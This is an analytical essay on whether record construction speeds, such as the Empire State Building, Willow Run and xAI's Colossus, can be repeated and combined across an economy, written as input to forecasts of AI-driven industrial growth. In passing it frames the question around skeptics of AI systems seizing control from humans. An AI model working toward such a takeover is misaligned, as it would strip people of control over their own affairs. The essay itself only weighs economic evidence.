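# Can record construction speeds be repeated and combined across a whole industrial base?

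## What a construction record measures and what people infer from it

A record build is a facility, such as a factory, shipyard, airport or data centre, that is known for being finished far faster than others of its kind. People have long cited record builds as feats of organisation, or as evidence that rich countries have forgotten how to build. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have cited them as evidence of how quickly a whole industrial economy could expand. That inference holds only if builders can keep up the pace on the next facility and on hundreds at the same time.

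Four well-known examples:

- The Empire State Building in New York: 410 days from the start of construction to the finish.
- The Pentagon, then the world's largest office building: 491 days.
- Marinship, a wartime shipyard in California: 197 days from the government's telegram to the first completed ship.
- Tesla's car plant in Shanghai: 168 days.

*Fast*, a web page by Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, lists the first three. It is probably the best-known collection of such records, and it also includes projects outside construction, such as the Apollo 8 Moon mission (134 days from decision to launch) and the first public use of the Git software (17 days). People arguing about AI also cite newer cases, such as Tesla's plant and xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis.

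### Why arguments about AI cite these records

Until now, a country that wanted to build much more has needed more workers, or more productive ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calls this the critical brake on physical production, because machines can keep getting cheaper but nobody can manufacture workers. Binder expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost) to remove this limit. It could plan and design factories and control the robots that build and staff them. Growth would then depend on how fast existing machines and buildings can be used to produce more of them. A factory makes nothing until it is built, so construction speed could become one of the limits on growth.

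The shortage of skilled planning might ease before the shortage of manual labour does. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human labourers, followed by fully autonomous robot factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that economic and military competition would push builders beyond today's rates, and that robots could work around the clock.

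People use construction records to estimate how fast factories could be built. In an earlier post, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder takes about six months as current best practice for building a large industrial facility, citing Tesla's 168 days as the example. He notes that most factories take one to two years. He thinks robot crews and better logistics could plausibly reduce construction time to three to six months. The slow end of that range is about what today's exceptional case already achieves.

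This is a version of the fast-buildout view, which holds that AI-directed industry could expand at or near the pace of today's best builds. Others see the same cases as exceptions, including takeover skeptics, who think physical and industrial obstacles would make it slow or unlikely for AI systems to seize control from humans. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same record to support more than one claim.

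### Four claims that a record might support

1. Someone can build this kind of facility this fast, at least once.
2. Builders can do it again at the same pace (repetition).
3. Builders can do it at many sites at the same time, each at record pace (stacking).
4. Builders can do it down a chain, where each facility needs the output of the one before (chaining).

A construction record directly establishes only that something can be built that fast once. An invented example shows how each of the other claims can be false even when the claim above it is true.

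Suppose a company builds a pump factory in six months instead of the usual eighteen because it found an empty hall that already had a power connection. The region has no other such hall, so the company fails to repeat that speed and takes fifteen months to build its next pump factory.

Now suppose there are plenty of halls, and the company builds one pump factory after another in six months each, using a crew of 400 specialist electricians who move from site to site. The electricians are a shared input, meaning one that several projects need but only one can use at a time. If the company starts ten factories in the same month, the crew can still finish only one every six months. The tenth opens after five years, so stacking fails even though the company can repeat the six-month build.

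If the company has ten crews, all ten factories open in month six, but they use up the lathes that suppliers had in stock. An eleventh pump factory needs lathes from a new lathe works, which in turn needs a furnace from a furnace works that hasn't been built. Suppose each of these three plants takes six months to build and another three months to ship anything the next one can use. If construction of each has to wait for that delivery, the furnace works ships in month 9, the lathe works ships in month 18, and the pump factory is finished in month 24. Three six-month records add up to only 18 months. In practice builders would overlap some of the work, which would help, but this chain falls short of record pace even though no site was slow.

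The American yards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War provide evidence about whether record speeds can be repeated and, to a degree, whether they can be combined, while a single skyscraper provides evidence about neither. Whether construction records support fast industrial growth therefore depends on which of the four claims that growth requires.

### What kind of bound a record gives

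A record puts a bound on the shortest possible time, and it does so from one side only. Write *R* for the record and *T* for the shortest time in which anyone could build that kind of facility under the same conditions. The record shows that

*T* ≤ *R*.

If a plant was built in 168 days, then 168 days is possible, and anyone who thought the minimum was a year was wrong. One case is enough to establish this, however unusual it was.

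The inequality gives no lower bound on *T*, which could be 160 days or 40. A takeover skeptic therefore cannot argue that robots would need six months because the best human crews did. Slow projects do not give a lower bound either. Collison's page includes a bus lane on Van Ness Avenue in San Francisco that took around 7,600 days from proposal to opening, but this is weak evidence of how long a bus lane needs to take. A lower bound has to come from something else, such as the time concrete takes to harden, which varies with the type of concrete.

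The record also does not measure the average, which cannot be shorter than *T* but can be longer by any amount. Two industries could share a record of six months while a typical project took seven months in one and three years in the other. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives a real example. New factories in China can take as little as six to nine months, though ten to twelve is usual, and in most Western countries the figure is two years or more. The usual time is the natural starting point for forecasting what hundreds of builders will do, and anyone who starts from the record instead needs to explain why the usual causes of delay would disappear. Proponents of the fast-buildout view argue that AI would remove many of them, but that claim needs separate evidence because the record cannot show it.

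### Which clock

All of this assumes that we know what *R* measures. Often we don't, because Collison's entries start and stop at different points. His 491 days for the Pentagon begin with construction, two months after the decision to proceed. His 197 days for Marinship begin with the telegram, 26 days before physical work started. Counted from the start of construction, as the Pentagon was, Marinship took 171 days. His 92 days for Tegel airport in Berlin run from the start of construction to the first landing, a month before the official opening. The Hustle's *Which ambitious projects were done the fastest?*, which shared the list with newsletter readers, acknowledged that the examples were not "apples-to-apples".

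The choice of end point can change a recorded time more than the choice of start. Matt Rickard, in *Why Fast?*, suggests that speed favours prototypes, and several of the times Collison records stop at the first working example. The Boeing 747's time, about 930 days, ends with the completion of one aircraft. Tesla's Shanghai plant also has two recorded times, 168 days in Binder's post and eight months from groundbreaking to trial production in Denain and Rivière's report.

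Construction time, which most records measure, runs from groundbreaking to a stated finish. Ramp-up is the period after completion in which a plant climbs to its planned output. Lead time runs from the decision to build until useful output, and includes design, orders, construction and ramp-up. A growing economy has to wait the full lead time before a new plant produces useful output. Denain and Rivière point out that putting up the building is the smaller part of making a factory. The builders also have to install and qualify the equipment, develop the process and have workers who can run it.

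Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built near Detroit, shows how much the clocks can differ. According to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*, the Army Air Corps first wanted Ford to build 100 part-finished B-24 heavy bombers a month, which two other plants would complete. In a memoir extract in Strategos' *Willow Run*, Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, describes working through the night and sketching on hotel notepaper a mile-long plant that would produce one complete bomber an hour.

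The main dates come from *Chronology*, a dated list of events at the plant and in its workers' housing. The Air Corps issued letters of intent on 21 February 1941, Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, and the plant produced its first B-24 on 10 September 1942. USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II* agrees about the groundbreaking. The museum account, The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, puts the start of construction in March, perhaps counting earlier site work. It also has parts production beginning in September 1941 and a formal dedication on 22 October. (USO has a dedication in June. Ceremonies make poor milestones.)

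| Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking, 18 April 1941 | Formal dedication, 22 October 1941 | 187 days |
| Groundbreaking, 18 April 1941 | First complete bomber, 10 September 1942 | 510 days |
| Letters of intent, 21 February 1941 | First complete bomber, 10 September 1942 | 566 days |
| Letters of intent, 21 February 1941 | About one bomber per working hour, March to April 1944 | A little over three years |

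Willow Run's build time could be given as six months or three years, both based on correct dates, depending on which dates are chosen as the start and end. An admirer could therefore cite the shorter figure and a critic the longer one.

Most of the difference comes from ramp-up. The Henry Ford counts 56 heavy bombers in all of 1942 and 37 in January 1943. The Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943) reported that in February Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, announced that there was "virtually no production" at the plant. That was harsh given January's output, but the plan called for one bomber an hour. Output rose to 146 in April, but in August the Army Air Forces confronted Ford over its repeated failure to meet production schedules. Sorensen wrote in his memoir that the plant came through "on schedule", which is hard to reconcile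 with this unless he meant a later schedule.

The hourly rate depends on which hours are counted. By The Henry Ford's count, workers completed 453 aircraft in 468 hours in April 1944. This is the source of the well-known figure of one every 63 minutes, although the division gives 62. Those were working hours, in two nine-hour shifts, six days a week. Over the 720 hours of the calendar month, the rate was one bomber every 95 minutes. Both rates were extraordinary, but they fell short of the 20 a day that Ford's president, Edsel Ford, had expected before the end of 1943, according to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943).

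Ford's Willow Run plant was slow by the standards of its own industry. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers but was the prime example of mass production of aircraft in 1944–45. Ford was new to bombers, and the government kept changing the design, which meant costly changes to an assembly line laid out for a fixed design. Other plants may not take six times as long as their buildings. But an AI-run economy building kinds of factory that nobody has run before might resemble Ford in 1942 more than an experienced aircraft maker.

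The delays also show why faster construction may not lead to earlier output. A project can finish no sooner than its longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, so saving time on other steps doesn't bring the finish forward. By October 1941 Ford's plant was already making parts, but it still needed nearly eleven months to complete a bomber, so quicker bricklaying would probably have gained little. Ford also had trouble keeping workers, whom the armed forces needed both as recruits and to build aircraft. Edsel Ford told the senators that more than 10,000 employees had left since the summer of 1942, about 5,000 of them for the armed forces. Housing lagged too, and the first public dormitories for bomber workers opened in February 1943, five months after the first aircraft was completed.

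A construction record can similarly omit time spent waiting for equipment. According to Binder's post, lead times for some specialised machines are over a year. A factory that depends on such a machine can still go up in six months if someone ordered the machine more than six months before groundbreaking, but the construction record then covers less than half of the wait.

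## Selection bias: why the fastest of many builds misleads about the next one

Even if a record covered the whole lead time, it would be a poor guide to the next build. People know about Tesla's Shanghai plant because it was built quickly, while factories that took an ordinary two years get little attention. This is selection bias, because people picked the example for its speed, so its speed is not typical. How far a record differs from the usual time depends on how many builds it was chosen from and how much their times vary.

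### The fastest of many

Suppose the median time to build a certain kind of factory is 24 months and build times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape suits durations because they cannot fall below zero but can run very long. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.4, half of all factories take between about 18 and 31 months.

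These numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the shape of the distribution. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) reports construction data suggesting that delays to individual activities follow a lognormal distribution. The shape may be different for whole factories, since the finding covers only parts of a project.

If *n* builders each put up one factory, and their times are independent, the chance that all of them take longer than *x* months is

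P(fastest > *x*) = [1 − F(*x*)]ⁿ,

where F(*x*) is the share of factories that take *x* months or less. In this example about 0.7% take nine months or less. Any one builder has about a 1 in 140 chance of managing it, but if a hundred builders try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about even.

| Factories built | Fastest, on average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 months | 24 months |
| 100 | 9 months | 24 months |
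| 1,000 | 6.6 months | 24 months |
| 10,000 | 5.2 months | 24 months |

In this example, the record falls only because there are more attempts, so a falling record isn't evidence of progress unless the typical time falls too. For the same reason, if builders in two countries are equally fast but one country builds ten times as many factories, that country has a 10 in 11 chance of holding the record.

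The result depends heavily on the spread. If the standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the fastest of 1,000 factories would take about 12.6 months. The bottom row of the table also shouldn't be taken too literally. A lognormal distribution has no minimum above zero, while real builders have to wait for concrete to harden, so real records must eventually stop falling. (A project that has to wait for every one of its suppliers has the opposite problem, because its timing depends on the slowest of many.)

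### Method and luck

What should we expect from the record holder's next factory? That depends on why the first one was fast. Some of the reasons are method, meaning whatever the builder can take to the next site, such as a good design, a better order of work or an experienced crew. The rest is luck, such as a dry winter or a subcontractor who happened to be free. We can write

log(time) = log(24) + method + luck,

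where both terms are negative for a fast build. Let *h* be the share of the variation (strictly, of the variance) that comes from method. If both terms follow bell curves and are independent, the median time for the same builder's next factory is

24 × (*R*/24)ʰ,

where *R* is the record in months. With a record of nine months:

- If speed is all method (*h* = 1), the next factory takes nine months.
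- If method accounts for three quarters of the variation, it takes about 11.5 months.
- If method accounts for half, it takes about 14.7 months.
- If method accounts for a quarter, it takes about 18.8 months.
- If speed is all luck (*h* = 0), it takes 24 months, like anyone else's.

After an extreme result, the next one is usually closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. A builder who sets a record can use the same method again but probably won't be as lucky. An observer who saw a builder take nine months and then fifteen might blame complacency or new regulations, although neither is needed to explain the change.

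The record holder is still a good builder to hire. When method and luck matter equally, the holder has about an 8% chance of building the next factory in nine months or less, compared with 0.7% for a builder picked at random. Both chances are far below the near-certainty that people assume when they put a record into a forecast.

The split also matters for the fast-buildout view because AI systems might copy the best methods to every site. If every builder in the example adopted the record holder's method, the typical time would fall from 24 months to about 15, which is a very large improvement but still well above the record. The best method among the hundred builders would cut the typical time further, to about 12 months, but nobody could identify that method from only one build each. The most direct way to estimate *h* is to look at the same builders' next builds.

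### Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it

Most people who cite construction records presumably know that they are exceptional, but it is not clear that knowing this helps much. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked people recruited online to bet on one of two unnamed start-up founders, a college graduate and a college dropout. Participants would win a bonus if their founder's company had reached a value of over a billion dollars.

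Before betting, one group saw five successful founders who had graduated, another saw five who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Both sets of examples were true and came from the same five companies, each of which had a graduate and a dropout among its founders.

The researchers also made the selection obvious. They told participants that there were many examples on the other side, and that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database. They then checked that participants had understood this and excluded those who answered incorrectly, which left 1,317 of the original 1,650.

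Of those who had seen examples of graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. At least three quarters of those who had seen examples said they were fairly confident or better, and many offered a reason they had not been given, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Participants had a 1 in 500 chance of receiving a one-dollar bonus, so careful thought earned them almost nothing. They also had to pick one founder or the other, which Lifchits and colleagues accept may have inflated the difference. And an engineer reading about factories might be harder to sway than an online worker guessing about start-ups. But the effect could also be stronger for construction records, because they usually come with a good story, while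 the examples in the study were just names in a table.

Lifchits and colleagues also point out that writers choose which successes to discuss, and then which feature of those successes to talk about. In an invented example, four of the five chosen successes share a feature, but only six of all 17 successes have it, and it is more common among failures. To assess a claim that fast projects had strong leaders or few rules, we therefore need to check how many slow projects had them too.

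### Eleven projects against two thousand

The economist Albert Hirschman's idea of the "hiding hand" shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of cases. In a 1967 book, Hirschman argued that planners underestimate a project's difficulty, start it for that reason, and then rescue it with ingenuity they had also underestimated. He drew on 11 development projects and thought the pattern was typical.

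Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. If he was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. On average, costs were 39% above forecast and benefits were about 10% below. They concluded that Hirschman's pattern held in 22% of cases and its opposite, which they call the malevolent hiding hand, in 78%.

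Those two percentages come from only 327 of the 2,062 projects, the ones with data on both costs and benefits, so the 22% represents about 72 projects. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, a later reply to critics, Flyvbjerg (2018) rounds the split to 80% and 20% and attributes it to all 2,062. The measures are also narrow, covering only construction cost and first-year use, such as the number of passengers on a new railway.

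Hirschman's defenders objected to the test on several grounds. Lepenies (2018) argued that a large statistical sample was the wrong way to judge a qualitative idea. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, argued that a count of first-year passengers would leave out wider effects on development. Flyvbjerg replied that such effects, where they exist, typically add only 10–20% to benefits. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called the test a straw man and found that the hiding hand prevailed in 161 projects funded by the World Bank. Flyvbjerg objected that Ika had relied on supervisors' memories of their own projects, scored on a seven-point scale where four of the points counted as success.

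That objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to a later study. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) compared the estimated economic value of 43 dams before and after construction. Hirschman's pattern appeared in 33% of them and the opposite in 21%. The first group gained $11.3 billion, and the second lost $2.3 billion. The study left out another 14 eligible projects because they lacked the data, and projects with good records may not be typical either.

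Hirschman may therefore have been right about hydropower, or at least about the World Bank's share of it. But the disagreement is now about which large sample to use and how to measure success. Hardly anyone defends the 11 projects as evidence of what is typical, and by Flyvbjerg's account both Ika and Room conceded that 11 was too few. One of the projects, a paper mill in what was then East Pakistan, later became what Ika called "a disastrous development failure".

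Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also note that they could easily have found cases in their own database to support Hirschman. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned but attracted 90% more use than planned. A light-rail line near Karlsruhe, Germany, cost 78% more and attracted 158% more use. With two thousand projects to choose from, a writer could fill a book with true cases like these. None of these studies measured construction speed, but a list of record builds is also made by searching many projects for the exceptional ones.

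### Starting from the whole class

The standard remedy is reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, sorts them by how long they took or how far they overran, and estimates where the planned project is likely to fall among them. The forecaster waits until after this step to consider what might make the new project different.

In *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), for example, a fifth of the comparison projects overran their schedules by more than 100%. A planner who wanted an 80% chance of finishing a ten-year project of this kind on time would therefore allow twenty years. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* offers a mathematical justification for applying the method to delays.

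The forecast can depend heavily on the choice of class. To estimate how long an advanced factory will take, a forecaster has to decide which countries and decades to count. Semiconductor factories, known as fabs, are an example. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used an industry database of about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. These fabs took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. That period includes installing the equipment but excludes design and permits before construction and the ramp-up afterwards.

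| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The changes over time are larger than most of these gaps. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. In China, the average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs rose from 75 to 95. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703, then fell to 642.

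The ranking also depends on fab size. Among the largest fabs, those able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, China had the shortest average build time, at 655 days, and Japan's was 666. Japan's lead in the table therefore partly reflects the kind of fab companies built there.

The sample also has a selection problem, because it includes only fabs that had started production by December 2020. A fab begun in 2018 is left out if it was still unfinished by then. The average construction times for the 2010s are therefore probably too low, and the American slowdown is, if anything, worse than it looks.

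More recent figures show a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, estimates construction times of about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte blames slow permits and American crews not working around the clock. Since permits are part of the explanation, these totals probably cover more of each project than VerWey's do.

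VerWey gives averages for groups of fabs, but not the median, the spread or the fastest time. An average is little help in estimating the record without the spread. If fab times had the same spread as the invented factories above, an average of 682 days would imply a median of about 630 days, and the fastest of 635 fabs would take about six months. With half that spread, the median would be about 670 days and the fastest would take about a year.

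### Was the Empire State Building normal for its time?

Some records might need less discounting because they were close to normal for their time and place. A build that looks astonishing today might have been an ordinary job for a good contractor of the period. If so, the record would be a fair guide to what builders could do under those conditions.

The Empire State Building is a good test because two other giant towers went up in Manhattan at almost the same time. In *Building fast and slow*, the construction writer Brian Potter calls its 21-month schedule for design and construction aggressive, but not unheard of. The Chrysler Building took 20 months to build. The Empire State's own contractor, Starrett Brothers and Eken, finished the 70-storey Bank of Manhattan tower at 40 Wall Street in less than a year. By duration alone, that was faster than the Empire State's 410 days of construction.

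But it was a much bigger building. The Skyscraper Museum's *Empire State Building* gives its rentable area as 2.1 million square feet, more than the other two combined. Dividing height and area by construction time gives a fairer comparison.

| Building | Construction time | Height | Rentable area (sq ft) | Feet of height per month | Sq ft per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire State | 410 days | 1,250 ft | 2.1 million | 93 | 156,000 |
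| 40 Wall Street | Under 12 months | 927 ft | 845,000 | Over 77 | Over 70,000 |
| Chrysler | 20 months | 1,046 ft | 850,000 | 52 | 43,000 |

The Empire State went up at most 20% faster than 40 Wall Street measured by height, and up to twice as fast, or slightly more, measured by floor area. Floor area probably overstates a large building's relative speed, because more crews can work at once on a bigger floor, while height ignores the extra work on each floor. The two construction times may also not have been measured in exactly the same way. ENR's *The ‘Race Into the Sky’ That Built the Empire State Building* gives 13 months for the Empire State, which fits the 410 days, but its builder, Paul Starrett, gave 11 months in his memoirs.

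The objection is partly right. The Empire State was exceptional for its size, but its pace was not vastly different from 40 Wall Street's. However, both went up in an unusually fast period for skyscraper construction. Nintil's *Building skyscrapers, and spending on major projects*, a 2018 blog post, compared towers over 200 metres by the height added per year of construction and found that both buildings stood out. American builders were slower before and after the Depression years. The underlying data give construction times only in whole years, which is crude for buildings that took about one, but the broad pattern is probably real.

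If conditions had stayed the same, builders should have beaten the Empire State Building's speed record by chance as the number of towers grew. Donnelly's *Skyscraper construction speed by city* describes a list by Potter of 986 skyscrapers completed between 2000 and 2020 alone. Yet in the late 1990s Willis and Friedman, historians of the Empire State Building, called its record unmatched in their *Architectural Notes*, and Nintil's later comparison found no newer tower of that height that was built faster. That comparison set aside some prefabricated Chinese buildings, which went up faster but were smaller. Either the Empire State was an extreme outlier, or skyscraper construction in general has slowed since. The second explanation seems likely to account for much of the record's survival.

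The builders' methods may explain some of the speed. The architects used standard parts wherever they could, so the 5,704 exterior aluminium panels came in only 18 variations. They kept the trades as independent of each other as possible, so that a delay to one wouldn't hold up the rest. A small railway on each floor carried materials from the hoists to the workers. The same contractor also built 40 Wall Street quickly, which is further evidence of skill, although both jobs took place in the same city under the same conditions, and the developers had chosen the firm partly for its speed.

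Kalayjian's 1996 MIT thesis, *Owner, Architect, Builder, Banker*, compares the Empire State Building with Worldwide Plaza, a Manhattan office tower finished in 1989. Each had about 2.5 million square feet of total floor space. The Empire State Building took 21 months from start to finish, including design, and Worldwide Plaza took 53.

Much of the work took about as long in both. Foundations took three months each time, lifts nine months and ten, and interior finishing eleven and twelve. The large differences lay elsewhere:

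- Public review took almost no time in 1929 and 17 months in the 1980s.
- Design took nine months for the Empire State and 18 for Worldwide Plaza.
- Steelwork took seven months and twelve, although the Empire State used three times as much steel.
- The exterior walls took seven months and 15.

The walls are the clearest example of speed that came from the building method. On the Empire State Building, stone and windows fitted into vertical metal tracks, so crews could install both at the same time. Worldwide Plaza had a layered brick wall, so some trades had to wait for others to finish. Another builder could copy the faster design, but not the Empire State Building's review period, which depended on the planning rules of 1929.

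Both teams also began construction before finishing the design. This overlap surely saved time, and people often give it as a reason for the Empire State's speed, but the team whose tower took 53 months also overlapped design and construction.

### What a record still proves

A record proves that a speed is possible, even if the builder was lucky and the project was selected for being the fastest. People with the cranes, trucks and telephones of 1930 put up the Empire State Building, with more than two million square feet of offices, in 410 days.

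A lucky record can also be useful to planners. Once they know why a build went quickly, they can sometimes create the same conditions on purpose, for instance by ordering a machine early or starting after the rainy season.

A record proves only that a speed was possible under the conditions of the original build. The Empire State Building's developers had an unusually large plot and almost no public review to wait for. The mayor also changed the building code to allow higher stresses in the steel, just as the steelwork was starting. The building took 410 days under those conditions, which doesn't show how long the same crew would have needed without them.

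## Why favourable conditions rarely coincide

Like the Empire State Building, other record builds owe their speed to a list of favourable conditions, which suggests an argument for why such builds are rare:

1. A record build needs several favourable conditions at once.
2. Each of these conditions is uncommon.
3. So the combination is rare.
4. So record builds will stay rare.

A takeover skeptic could dismiss the records as flukes by arguing that favourable conditions rarely coincide. Taken literally, the fourth line is trivial, because a build only counts as a record if most others are much slower. Industrial growth depends on whether today's record pace will stay rare.

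The first line also needs care because people usually list the conditions after a project has succeeded, and some of them may have saved no time. The length of the list depends on who writes it, too. Power could be one condition or four: a grid connection, transformers, generators and fuel.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a record needs six conditions, and half of all projects have each one. If the conditions are independent, the share of projects with all six is

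(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

So even common conditions can rarely coincide. But most of that rarity comes from assuming the conditions are independent, when in practice they often share a cause. For example, a rich, well-connected sponsor is more likely to get the site, the equipment and the permits.

Suppose one project in five has such a sponsor, who secures each condition with probability 0.9, while the other sponsors manage 0.4. Each condition is still present in half of all projects, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. The share with all six is now

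0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%.

Seven times as many projects have all six conditions as would if the conditions were independent, although no single condition is more common. The correlation between any two conditions is only 0.16, which a casual look at past projects could easily miss. About 97% of the projects with all six conditions have a strong sponsor, but only 53% of the projects with a strong sponsor have all six.

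If each of six conditions is present in half of projects, the share of projects with all six could be anything from zero to 50%. It would be about 1.6% if the conditions were independent, and could be lower if they work against each other, as they might where remote sites have spare power but few electricians.

Small changes to the list of conditions also matter. If builders can meet each condition in two independent ways, and each way is open to half of them, the share of builders that meet all six rises from 1.6% to 18%. If the six conditions are split into twelve, each with even odds, the share falls to 0.02%. Anyone who quotes a tiny probability for a record build should explain why the conditions are independent and why there are that many.

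### The O-ring model

In the conjunction argument, each condition is either present or absent. In Michael Kremer's model, from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), each part of a job can also be done more or less well. The theory is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, where one faulty component among thousands destroyed the vehicle.

In the model, a product requires *n* tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task, on average. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Expected output is

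E(*y*) = *k*ᵅ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*,

where *k* is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. The important part is the product in brackets.

With six workers at *q* = 0.8 each, the product keeps about 26% of its full value. Making five of them perfect would raise that to 80%, but the gain would disappear if the sixth worker's *q* fell from 0.8 to 0.26. Hiring more people doesn't help, because Kremer assumes two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one within the same chain of tasks.

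Construction time can be even less forgiving, because only the critical path matters. If a data centre's power takes 24 months and everything else takes four, halving the four gains nothing, whereas in Kremer's model it would at least help a little. (A part that is late but off the critical path costs nothing, which the model doesn't allow for either.)

How much a weak part matters also depends on whether anything can replace it. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper by the economist Charles Jones, applies the weak-link idea to whole economies. Problems anywhere in a production chain can cut output substantially, but only if the inputs are complements, meaning that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. A builder who can use generators while waiting for a grid connection, for example, avoids a weak link.

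Kremer's model also gives a reason to doubt that favourable conditions are independent. Suppose a firm's output is the skill level of one worker multiplied by that of a second. Replacing a second worker of skill 0.4 with one of skill 0.9 adds 0.45 to output if the first worker's skill is 0.9, but only 0.20 if it is 0.4. The firm with the better first worker will therefore pay more for the better second worker, so skilled workers end up together. In the same way, a company that already has a site, chips and money will outbid others for the power it still needs. Good conditions should then occur together more often than by chance, as in the example with strong sponsors.

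### Colossus in 122 days

The first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is a practical example of such a list. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built it to train the Grok chatbot on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk's announcement on 2 September 2024 that it took 122 days "from start to finish". NVIDIA (2024) and Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour sponsored by Supermicro, which helped build the data centre, give the same figure. NVIDIA adds that training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived. All three versions come from companies with a stake in the project or from work they paid for.

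It isn't clear when the 122-day count began. Counting back gives a start date of 3 May, but Fortune reports that xAI chose the site only in June. The count may include private preparations, in which case the physical work took less than 122 days. The end point is also unclear, because a cluster can be brought online before it can run at full power.

Colossus's 122-day build time is more exceptional by some comparisons than others. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate of around 15 months for other large training clusters, which would make Colossus nearly four times as fast. But xAI started with an existing building. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation when it estimates opening dates from satellite images, and xAI took only about a fifth less time than that. The fairest comparison is probably somewhere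 in between, because the 150 days is a working assumption and xAI had to convert an old factory.

At least six conditions made this speed possible.

xAI leased a former Electrolux factory with 785,000 square feet of floor space, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). The factory already had air conditioning, a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds.

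**Power.** The local utility expected the site to need 150 megawatts at full capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations* reports that the site could draw only 7 megawatts from the grid at launch, enough for 4% of the chips. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers. In a letter criticising the company, Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, counts at least 16 turbines by 12 June 2024, with a combined capacity of 105 megawatts. By September the utility had also approved 50 megawatts from the grid, which would just bring the total to the required 150 megawatts if every turbine was running. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power supplier, later approved more than 100 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*.

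xAI needed 100,000 of the world's most sought-after chips, and Musk could move orders between his companies. Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X* describes an Nvidia memo about 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla. They went to X, Musk's social media company, and Tesla was to receive X's later orders in exchange. These chips may never have reached xAI's Memphis site, but the swap shows that Musk had control over deliveries that few other builders had.

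**Cooling.** xAI had access to the factory's cooling tower and about a million gallons of water a day, roughly 3% of the local wellfield's capacity. It also used a custom liquid-cooling system, which Musk said nobody had tried at scale, according to R&D World.

xAI said it raised $6 billion in May 2024, the month the 122 days apparently began. The chips in the Tesla swap were worth over $500 million. At the same price per chip, 100,000 would cost more than $4 billion.

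**Local consent.** The mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities knew about the project in advance, and utility officials signed non-disclosure agreements. Michigan Public found that several council members learned of it only the night before the announcement on 5 June, or on the day itself. The county health department said it had no authority over turbines that stayed for less than a year, so xAI ran them without air permits. Pallone argues that this was illegal. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and approval took 180 days, longer than the whole build.

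Losing either the turbines or the factory would not have stopped xAI's project, but it would probably have kept xAI from setting the record. Most of the chips would have stayed switched off without the turbines, even if xAI had finished everything else in 122 days. Without the factory, xAI would have needed to put up a building first.

### What a second builder could have

*Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development* (Romer, 1993) distinguishes countries that lack physical objects, such as factories and roads, from countries that lack the knowledge to create value in a modern economy. The distinction is useful here because any number of builders can use an idea at the same time, but a turbine powering one data centre cannot power another.

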